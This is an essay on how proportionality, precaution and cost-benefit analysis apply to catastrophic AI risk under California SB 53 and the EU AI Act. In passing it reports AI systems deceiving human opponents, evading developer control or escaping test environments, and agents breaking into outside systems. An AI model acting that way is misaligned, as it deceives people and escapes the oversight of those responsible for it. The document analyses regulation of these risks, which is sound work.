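# Proportionality, precaution and cost-benefit analysis applied to low-probability catastrophic AI risk

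## The problem of small probabilities and extreme losses

Governments have three established ways of deciding whether a safety rule is worth adopting. European courts review its proportionality, lawmakers and regulators in many countries invoke the precautionary principle, and American agencies weigh its benefits against its costs. Lawyers and economists developed these methods mostly for hazards such as chemicals and power stations, where past accidents or laboratory tests give some idea of how often harm occurs.

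Regulators have much less evidence about advanced AI. Suppose a company is about to release an AI model. Some experts tell the regulator that the model could help a small group build a biological weapon, or could escape its developer's control, and that mass death might follow. Other experts of equal standing put the chance close to zero or refuse to estimate it. The regulator has to choose a rule now, even if that rule is to leave the company alone.

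Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, starts from much the same problem and observes that policymakers commonly ignore it. When he wrote, no public regulatory cost-benefit assessment had tried to value the control of a misaligned or hostile AI. He lists several explanations, including that people tend to disregard events they have never experienced and that voters do not reward politicians for spending money now to prevent a disaster 50 years away.

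### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or comparable loss. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of some permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Lawmakers and scholars draw these lines in very different places.

U.S. federal law has defined existential risk and global catastrophic risk since December 2022. Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code, existential risk covers only outcomes that would result in human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Neither definition sets a numerical threshold, but Phillips-Robins reserves the word "catastrophic" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He includes the Covid-19 pandemic, which had killed an estimated 22 million people when he was writing.

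California set its bar far lower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law firm Goodwin, in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), calls it the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two losses in a single incident:

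- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form. The statute defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

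So a chemical release that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody could qualify under the California statute. Phillips-Robins's threshold is at least 200,000 times higher. The figure of 50 is also a political choice. An earlier draft of the bill used 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The statute quantifies only the harm. It describes the required probability only as "foreseeable" and "material", which leaves open whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is enough.

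Some researchers argue that extinction would be far worse than a catastrophe that killed most people, because survivors could rebuild. Phillips-Robins finds this at least plausible but treats the two together, because policies that guard against one will generally guard against the other. This is reasonable for choosing safety measures but less suitable for cost-benefit calculations, since anyone who counts all the people who might have lived in the future can make the loss from extinction almost as large as they like.

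### Expected value, and why equal sums can feel unequal

Economists compare an improbable disaster with an ordinary one by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Take a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, and otherwise no deaths at all:

(1/10,000 × 1,000,000) + (9,999/10,000 × 0) = 100 expected deaths

An industrial process that is certain to kill 100 people also has an expected loss of 100 lives. On expected value alone, the two cases are equally bad, and a regulator should be willing to pay the same to remove either, even though in the first case almost certainly nobody dies.

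*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) recounts a thought experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Expected deaths are 200 in each case, but many readers will feel that the cases differ, and they won't all rank them the same way. Sunstein would deal with the most catastrophic problem first, because he thought losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people. He also worried that in practice this problem might be dealt with last, since people often neglect low-probability dangers.

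Losing several people at once is not always worse than losing them separately, however. The President and Vice President of the United States do not fly together, so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of them defective, and thought they should all board the same one. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, and flying together nearly removes the chance that some of them will be left to mourn the others.

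Rheinberger and Treich define catastrophe aversion as preferring, between two risks with the same average number of deaths, the one whose death toll varies less. They looked for it in surveys that put people in the position of a social planner, and mostly found the reverse. Of the 19 results in their summary table, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to aversion and three are mixed. In one study of 222 people, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

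It is doubtful how far these findings apply to AI. The choices were hypothetical, most put fewer than 1,000 lives at stake, and wording could reverse the answers. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred the certain option when outcomes were described as lives saved, and 78% preferred the gamble when they were described as deaths. One of the three studies that did find aversion concerned nuclear accidents, which Rheinberger and Treich describe as rare and largely beyond the individual's control. An AI model escaping its developer seems more like a nuclear accident in these respects than like an accident on the road or the Underground.

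Some regulators have built an aversion to large accidents into their rules anyway. Engineers draw a limit line, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook, writes in this form:

probability of more than *n* deaths ≤ *C* / *n*^α

Here *C* sets the height of the line and α its steepness. An accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times less likely if α = 1, which is risk neutral, and a hundred times less likely if α = 2. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) reports that European practice had converged on α = 2 for major accidents, with a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 per year for an accident with up to one fatality. Although that line was not meant for AI, extending it to a million deaths would give a maximum yearly probability of 10^-15, compared with 10^-9 for a risk-neutral line from the same starting point. If the 1 in 10,000 in the example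 is a yearly figure, it far exceeds both limits.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is more hesitant. Its *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, quotes the principle that judgments about costly precautions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* adds that current policy is not to enforce risk reduction for that reason alone. Many agencies justify giving large accidents extra weight by citing society's aversion to them, but Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, objected that there had been no evidence that lay people want this.

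Standard cost-benefit analysis contains no such weight. The analyst multiplies expected deaths by a single money value per death prevented, so the AI model and the industrial process come out identical, as Rheinberger and Treich point out. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has in some circumstances even let agencies treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero. Depending on the approach an agency uses, it may therefore treat the same 1 in 10,000 chance as worse than 100 certain deaths, as equal to them, or as no risk at all.

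### Degrees of not knowing

All these calculations took the probability of 1 in 10,000 as given. For AI, the probability itself is usually disputed, and people tend to use the word "uncertainty" for four different conditions that are worth separating.

In the strict sense, **risk** means that both the outcomes and their probabilities are known. (The phrase "catastrophic risk" is looser and applies even when the probability is unknown.) For example, suppose a filter is meant to block requests for help with weapons, and its developer finds that it misses 30 of 100,000 representative requests. The regulator can then use a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000 for requests of that kind.

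**Bounded uncertainty** means that the probability lies within known limits, with no reason to favour any value between them. Suppose experts agree that the chance of a model enabling an attack that kills a million people is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths then lie between 10 and 1,000. If a rule would eliminate the danger and saving ten lives would justify its cost, the regulator can adopt it without a more precise estimate. She cannot decide from the limits alone if the rule would have to save 500 lives to justify its cost.

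Under **Knightian uncertainty**, we can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished this kind of uncertainty from risk in 1921. People losing control of AI systems in the next fifty years is a natural example, because the outcome is easy to describe but there is no track record from which to calculate its probability. John Maynard Keynes wrote of such questions that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Phillips-Robins, who quotes him, thinks the category is useless to policymakers. A regulator who declines to restrict a model has acted as if the danger were small enough to accept, whether or not she wrote down a number. That describes her choice accurately, but it does not show that the probability implied by her choice deserves any trust, and much of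 the later disagreement is about this difference.

Under **ignorance**, even some of the possible outcomes are unknown. The legal scholar Kolt, writing on what he calls algorithmic black swans, classes many large-scale AI risks as "unknown unknowns", which by definition nobody can reliably forecast. His evidence is that new abilities have surprised the systems' developers. One model failed completely at certain logic and mathematics questions until its developers trained it for longer, after which it answered almost perfectly. Another, trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy, unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents. Developers observe only the abilities they test for, so a regulator may write rules about weapons and cyberattacks while the model's most dangerous ability is one nobody has thought to look for.

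A decision-maker assessing a single AI model may have, at the same time, a failure rate for its filter, a range of estimates for the weapons danger, no figure for loss of control, and no complete list of other dangers. Waiting can help, because research sometimes turns ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into measurable risk, but millions of people may be using the model before that happens.

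### Three methods, two disagreements

The opening findings of SB 53 use the language of all three methods. Policy should "balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks", AI developers should exercise "reasonable precaution", and their care should be "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". These phrases are statements of purpose in the statute, although similar words are used elsewhere for tests that a rule can fail.

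**Proportionality review** grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian administrative law, where judges used it to restrain the police. EU treaties now bind the Union's institutions to it. A court examines whether a measure is suitable for its aim, necessary, and not excessive. Legislators apply the same test while drafting, knowing that a company may later challenge the measure.

The **precautionary principle** is the rule that scientific uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to withhold protective measures. It comes from West German environmental policy of the 1970s, and governments adopted it internationally in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Legislators and regulators rely on it to act before scientists agree. In the European Union, courts check whether the legislators or regulators had enough evidence to act.

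**Cost-benefit analysis** comes from welfare economics and compares a rule's total benefits with its total costs, in money where possible. American presidents have required it of federal agencies since 1981. The current framework is based on Executive Order 12866 of 1993 and Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance. The order does not bind legislatures, so California could lower its threshold from 100 people to 50 without doing this analysis.

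Supporters of the different methods disagree most about what evidence is enough. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths gives an expected toll of 100, while a 1 in 10 million chance gives an expected toll of 0.1. That difference can decide whether a costly rule is justified, and nobody can run an experiment to find out which probability is right. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis want a well-supported estimate, even a rough one. Defenders of precaution reply that a credible threat should be enough, because conclusive proof might arrive only with the disaster. A court reviewing proportionality has to decide how much doubt it will accept in the evidence for placing a heavy burden on a company. AI safety researchers offer probabilities, but whether those forecasts count as evidence is also disputed.

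Expected-value and worst-case reasoning also differ in how they treat the benefits that precaution gives up. California's legislature expected AI to bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. Suppose that holding the model back for a year would delay a treatment and lead to 150 deaths, while releasing it would lead to 100 expected deaths. Comparing expected deaths favours release, but comparing worst cases still favours delay. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a major long-term defect that the trials missed. A regulator who looked only at the worst outcome would have to reject it. With AI, both release and delay can carry catastrophic risk, because a model that might help someone start a pandemic might also help to stop one.

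## European proportionality review and the EU AI Act

Suppose the European Union ordered a company to keep its new model off the market until outside experts had tested it for weapons knowledge. The company could ask a court to strike down the order as disproportionate. Judges would then apply up to four legal tests, and the order would have to pass all of them.

Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union makes this test binding. Union action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties", and a protocol to the treaties requires lawmakers to keep burdens on companies, citizens and public authorities small and in proportion to the aim. Winter recounts in *Ecological proportionality* that German courts had gradually extended the test from the police to other officials and finally to parliament, and that the European Court of Justice adopted it in its early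 case law on basic rights.

### The four questions

Lawyers word the test in slightly different ways. Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, gives a standard version with four stages.

A court first checks that the measure has a legitimate aim. It asks whether the measure could serve some interest that the state may properly pursue, not what lawmakers actually intended. Möller's example of an illegitimate aim is moral disapproval of homosexuality, which could not justify the British army's ban on gay soldiers. Preventing mass death is clearly a legitimate aim, so an AI safety rule should pass this step.

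The measure must also be suitable, meaning that it helps the aim at least a little. Few laws fail this test. In *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, the German legal theorist Robert Alexy describes one that did. It required everyone who wanted a hunting licence to pass a shooting examination, including people who wanted to hunt only with falcons. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the requirement unsuitable for falconers because it saw no way that shooting skills would improve falconry.

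Necessity is a harder test. A measure fails it if a less intrusive one would work equally well. German lawmakers once banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court struck down the ban because a label would have protected shoppers just as well.

A company ordered to let outsiders test its model might offer to run the tests itself, which would certainly be less intrusive. But this alternative would work "equally well", and so defeat the order, only if the company's tests found dangers as reliably as the outsiders' tests. There is no agreed way to measure this, and a company that can't show its tests are as reliable will probably lose on this point.

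The last question is whether a measure's burden is excessive compared with what it achieves. A rule can have a good aim, work, and be the mildest rule that works, but still fail because its burden is too great for its benefit. Most of the argument about catastrophic risk falls under this question.

### Why EU courts rarely annul legislation

The Court of Justice applies the four questions to legislation less strictly than their wording suggests. In *Fedesa* (1990), companies challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, arguing that it had no scientific basis. The Court upheld the ban, saying it would strike down such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" for its objective. It reasoned that the treaties gave the legislature political responsibility for the choice, so judges should not make it again. The Court has since taken the same approach in other fields where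 lawmakers must make political choices and complex assessments.

There is also a practical reason. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that some decisions need a complex, case-by-case assessment of evidence, which a court would be no better placed to carry out in hindsight. They cite *TU München* (1991), in which the Court held that the Commission needs discretion in technical matters.

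But the university won that case, in which it wanted to import an electron microscope duty-free. The Court found that the experts who advised the Commission lacked the necessary technical knowledge. So judges who will not reassess a technical conclusion may still ask whether competent people reached it carefully, and a regulator who restricts an AI model should expect that question.

Some critics think even lenient review goes too far. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes two of their arguments, that balancing deprives basic rights of their force and that it takes decisions away from elected parliaments. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a German constitutional judge, made the second argument in the 1990s. The "manifestly inappropriate" standard partly addresses his concern, but it lets some poorly reasoned laws survive.

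An AI company would therefore find it difficult to challenge the AI Act as a whole. It would have a better chance of challenging a decision against one model, because it could dispute the facts of its own case. If the decision imposes a fine, the Act lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Alexy's weight formula

None of this explains how to compare a burden with a benefit. Alexy's answer starts from what he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. He turned this into a formula. For a principle *i* that conflicts with a principle *j*, it reads:

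W(i,j) = (I_i × W_i × R_i) / (I_j × W_j × R_j)

*I* is the intensity of the interference with a principle or, for the competing principle, how much it would suffer if the state did not act. Intensity can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). *W* is the principle's abstract weight, meaning its importance independent of the case. *R* is the reliability of the factual assumptions, which can be certain (1), plausible (1/2) or not evidently false (1/4). Principle *i* wins if the result is above 1, and principle *j* wins if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the legislature free to act or not.

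Alexy illustrates the balancing with a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression, which scores 4. It thought the first insult, one of a series of silly nicknames, did moderate harm at most, which scores 2. As 4/2 = 2, free expression outweighed the harm, and damages for that insult were disproportionate. The second insult was a serious humiliation, which also scores 4, so the result was 4/4 = 1 and the award for it could stand. The numbers are Alexy's way of setting out the reasoning of the judges, who did not make these calculations themselves.

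The same can be done for a rule on AI. Take a grave harm with weak evidence behind it, and a rule that places a certain but moderate burden on the developer. Assume that safety and the freedom to do business have equal abstract weight, so that the weights cancel out:

- harm: 4 × 1/4 = 1
- burden: 2 × 1 = 2

The developer's freedom outweighs the safety interest by 2 to 1, so the burden fails the proportionality test. This table gives the outcome for other combinations, all of which assume a grave harm and a burden that is certain to occur.

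| Evidence for the grave harm | Harm score | Light burden (1) | Moderate burden (2) | Serious burden (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 1 | Stalemate, rule may stand | Rule fails | Rule fails |
| Plausible | 2 | Rule stands | Stalemate, rule may stand | Rule fails |
| Certain | 4 | Rule stands | Rule stands | Stalemate, rule may stand |

A moderate burden may survive review if the danger is "plausible" but fails if it is merely "not evidently false". Both sides would therefore argue mostly about whether the danger is plausible. An EU court reviewing legislation would apply a less exact test, asking only whether the lawmakers' own weighing was manifestly wrong.

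The formula also has no separate term for how likely the harm is. Its reliability term measures how good the evidence is. The developer who found that a filter missed 30 of 100,000 dangerous requests has very reliable evidence of a rare failure. Someone applying the formula has to decide whether to account for that rarity with a lower score for the harm's intensity, a lower reliability score, or not at all.

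### A scale that stops at four

With equal abstract weights, the largest result the formula can produce is (4 × 1) / (1 × 1/4) = 16. A thousand deaths, a million deaths and human extinction all score 4. Under expected value, by contrast, a harm a thousand times larger counts a thousand times as much at the same probability.

A good argument for capping magnitude is that, without a limit, a government could justify almost any restriction by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster, and basic rights would protect nobody. Alexy also has a practical reason. He once considered a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and concluded that lawyers could not work with it. Each number in his formula stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", that somebody must defend with arguments. Lawyers can argue over whether a harm is serious, but it is hard to imagine them arguing productively over whether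 it is 40,000 times as serious as another.

The argument against the cap is that the size of a harm matters, so a method that treats a thousand deaths the same as extinction leaves out something important. A rule that imposes a moderate burden on weak evidence fails with or without the cap.

The scale also has a less noticed floor. A danger that is not evidently false never scores below a quarter of what a certain danger would. The two earlier estimates of the chance that a model kills a million people, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, differ a thousandfold in expected deaths. If the evidence for both estimates is equally thin and both harms count as grave, the formula gives them the same score. It can therefore give too little weight to a large danger and too much to a negligible one.

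The scale can go above 4. In *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues applied the formula to a 2023 draft of the AI Act and gave the highest category a score of 16. They tested whether the legal duties attached to each of the Act's risk categories were out of proportion to the values at stake, and suggested that a result between 1 and 4 was tolerable. They left out the reliability factor for simplicity. That may be harmless for a CV-sorting program, but reliability is the factor people disagree about most when the risk is catastrophic.

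Put reliability back, keep their top score of 16, and the earlier case comes out the other way. The harm scores 16 × 1/4 = 4 against a burden of 2, so the rule stands. The only thing that has changed is one more step at the top of the scale, and there is no legal authority on whether that step should exist. (Their own worked examples use the value 8, which does not appear on the scale they set out for those factors.)

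This fits an objection in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*. Multiplying and dividing make sense only on a ratio scale, where one thing can be worth twice as much as another, and it is doubtful that constitutional values can be measured that way. If they can't, the formula is best used as a checklist that requires the parties to state which premise they dispute, and it should not be relied on to settle close cases. The cap also seems easier to defend in court, where it protects individuals from speculation, than in a legislature, which can compare the sizes of disasters before it writes the rule.

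### How the AI Act picks out dangerous models

The EU's lawmakers described the AI Act as risk-based, with stricter duties for greater dangers, and justified this structure by proportionality. Article 3 defines risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

The rules for the most capable models use a different concept, "systemic risk". A general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, poses systemic risk if its high-impact capabilities could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and if that harm could spread widely through the products built on it. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

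Unlike California's definition, this one sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Recital 110, which is explanatory and creates no duties, gives a better idea of the risks lawmakers had in mind. They include major accidents, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. They also include loss of control, such as unintended problems in keeping models aligned with human intent and models that copy themselves or train other models.

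The Act uses training computation as a stand-in for high-impact capabilities, which nobody can measure directly. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. That is a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission, but can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold as technology develops.

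Lawyers would call the compute threshold a reasonable way to save effort. A regulator who had to prove danger before demanding any information would often be too late, and a developer that spends heavily on training can afford to explain in writing why its model is harmless. But training compute is a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one if its developers trained it better or if someone connects it to a power grid. Politics also influenced these rules. French and German officials pressed for lighter treatment of general-purpose models to protect the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

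A developer whose model stays in the category has four further duties under Article 55:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level;
- to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

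These burdens are modest compared with a ban. A developer would probably struggle to argue that they are more than moderate on Alexy's scale, and a court could uphold them if the danger is plausible.

### Is this really regulation by risk?

The Act's definitions of risk and of a model with systemic risk do not fit together well. Under Article 3, risk depends on probability, but whether a model counts as having systemic risk depends on its capabilities and how far its effects could reach. A model might qualify even if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10 million. This is a serious problem if "risk-based" is supposed to mean that duties rise with expected harm.

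A second criticism is that the AI Act has no general rule allowing a remaining risk to be defended by pointing to a benefit that outweighs it, as manufacturers can do under European medical device law. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds new uses to the list of high-risk systems, but only as one factor among many. If holding a model back would delay a medical treatment, nothing in the definition of systemic risk requires anyone to consider the patients affected. A court or the Commission would have to weigh their interests when applying the general principle of proportionality.

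Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more broadly that lawmakers did not know what general-purpose models might do, and turned that uncertainty into a legal category instead of resolving it. The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular, because it compares the most advanced models with the most advanced models. The compute threshold is easy to apply, and about 25 models had passed it by 2025, but it does not specify which harms a developer should prevent. Carey warns about writing unsettled science into law, citing EU rules on the mesh size of fishing nets. The rules were meant to let small fish escape, but scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large ones, because removing them weakened the breeding stock.

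Carey also objects that the companies creating the risk play a large part in defining it. They have the technical expertise, helped draft the guidance, and are likely to concentrate on dangers that engineers can measure. He still wants general-purpose AI to be regulated.

His description is accurate, but an open category has an advantage when some of the possible outcomes are unknown. If the lawmakers of 2024 had written a closed list of harms with a probability for each, developers would have had more legal certainty, but the list might have left out the ability that turned out to matter. With an open category, somebody has to decide later how much risk is too much.

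### How much risk may remain

For high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or hiring, Article 9 requires developers to reduce risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk either. Lawyers often compare the approach to a British safety principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". As Novelli and colleagues explain the principle, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. This test works reasonably well for a factory, where engineers can estimate what another valve would cost and how many accidents it would prevent. It works less well for lost privacy or discrimination, which have no natural unit, or for loss of control over an AI model, where the size of the remaining risk is disputed.

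Article 55 gives even less guidance, requiring developers of the most capable models to mitigate systemic risks without specifying how much mitigation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published on July 10, 2025, fills much of this gap. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

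The Code's chapter on safety and security singles out four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must decide in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable, and must justify its criteria. The company sets measurable tiers, defined mainly by what the model can do. For weapons, a model might reach one tier when it can give a novice substantial help in making a known pathogen. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company then adds a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something and its safeguards may fail.

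If the risk is acceptable by these criteria, the company may go ahead with development, release or use. If it isn't, or soon won't be, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market, and then assess the risk again.

Tiers based on capability are a sensible answer to Knightian uncertainty, because a company can test whether its model gives a novice working instructions without knowing how many novices want to kill a million people. But someone still has to decide which tier is too dangerous, and under the Code the company makes the first decision. Some regulators use limit lines for industrial accidents, which set a maximum probability for a given number of deaths, but the Code has no such limit. Two developers with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths could justify opposite conclusions, and the Commission would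 have to work out whether either was wrong. The Code's passage on precaution bears on what the Commission should do when the evidence is unclear.

### Proportionate testing

Mougan and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far to apply the proportionality test to frontier models. Their work came out of workshops held by the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Several of them work there, although they wrote in a personal capacity. They ask how much testing a regulator may demand, which is a narrower question than whether a model is too dangerous to release.

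A suitable test has to provide useful information about the danger. The four suggested criteria are that the test should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate to the specific danger and follow good measurement practice. A test is of little use if every new model gets full marks or if every model fails completely.

To decide whether a test is necessary, the regulator compares it with other tests. It is necessary if no other test is less burdensome and at least as informative. The burden includes money, computing time and staff, as well as intrusion, such as testers needing access to sensitive parts of the model.

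They apply this to one danger, a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software, and compare three existing sets of tests. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model the pieces of code in which researchers have planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more kinds of task, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. Each can provide a level of information that neither of the others provides more cheaply, so each is "necessary" at its own level, and the necessity step gives no basis for choosing between them.

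The choice is left to the balancing stage, where the regulator considers the model's risk profile, her confidence in that profile and the developer's size. Mougan and colleagues propose starting with the cheap test. If the model clearly fails even when given the flawed code, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world and testing can stop. If it does well, or the result is unclear, the regulator moves on to harder tests until she is confident enough in her estimate.

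Alexy's table helps explain why this is attractive. A cheap test is a light burden, which may be justified even when the claim of danger is only "not evidently false". If the test finds something worrying, the danger becomes plausible, and the regulator can justify a moderate burden that would have failed review before the test. The regulator doesn't need to settle the probability of catastrophe before acting.

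Stopping after a failed test is safe only if the testers drew out everything the model could do, and testers can only look for dangers that somebody has thought of. The paper says that nobody yet has a good way to measure how informative a test is or to weigh that against its burden, and that the final choice needs a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". A court would therefore have little to check that judgment against for now.

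### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict access to them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

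The AI Act gives the Commission powers of increasing severity. Article 91 lets it request documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 93 allows it to require mitigation when an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and also to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. This sequence reflects the necessity test, since the Commission will find it hard to defend a recall if a request for information and a new safeguard would have been enough.

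So far the Commission has mostly used its mildest enforcement power, requesting information. It sent its first formal requests in late August, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions and about 20 companies received the copyright questions, TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how to do outside evaluations. By October 11 it was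 reviewing the replies. Arab 48 notes that a request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

The Commission sharpened its language after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems. A Commission spokesman said on September 11 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, regards this as the first time the Commission has publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

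In October, Virkkunen confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents their agents had caused, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. One was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The inquiry may lead to a dispute over whether the Act applied, because some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

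That reading fits the Act's purpose, since a model that escapes during testing is close to what Recital 110 describes. It also means the Commission can step in only after containment has failed. If a company challenges a decision in court, the judges may look closely at how the Commission reached it, as they did in the microscope case. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff as enforcement began. A scientific panel of 60 experts also advises the Commission, and a court could reasonably ask whether they had enough time and access to understand the model they were judging.

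## The precautionary principle in European law

If the Commission ever restricts an AI model, experts will probably still disagree about how dangerous the model is. Proportionality limits how strict the restriction may be. The precautionary principle determines whether the Commission may act on incomplete evidence. EU institutions and courts developed this principle in disputes over beef, pesticides and animal feed.

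### From Rio to the EU treaties

Governments gave the principle its best-known form at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. The commitment is modest, because governments can still decline to act for other reasons.

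The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 brought the precautionary principle into EU law, in a provision that is now Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article does not define the principle, but it bases environmental policy on it and requires lawmakers to consider the available scientific data and the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.

EU judges have applied the precautionary principle beyond environmental policy, although the treaty article that sets it out is about the environment. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a case on farm policy, the Court of First Instance reasoned that environmental policy also aims to protect human health, and that health protection is part of every other EU policy, so precaution applies in those policies too. Ferri (2025) describes precaution as now a general principle of EU law, although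 parts of its structure are still unclear. An AI rule meant to prevent mass death should therefore be able to rely on the principle, though this would be harder to argue for a rule meant only to protect privacy.

### Weak and strong precaution

People who argue about the precautionary principle often have different rules in mind. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) cites a count of 19 versions and arranges the main ones from weak to strong.

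In the weak version of the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration uses, uncertainty does not justify inaction. A regulator may act before the science is complete, but needs fairly good grounds to believe there is a danger and will rarely ban anything. In the moderate version, uncertainty about a sufficiently serious threat justifies action, such as wide safety margins, while research continues. In the strong version, uncertainty shifts the burden of proof, so whoever wants to carry out a risky activity must first show that it is safe. The standard example is the Wingspread Statement, which a conference of scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists drew up in the 1990s. It also dropped the requirement that the threatened harm be serious.

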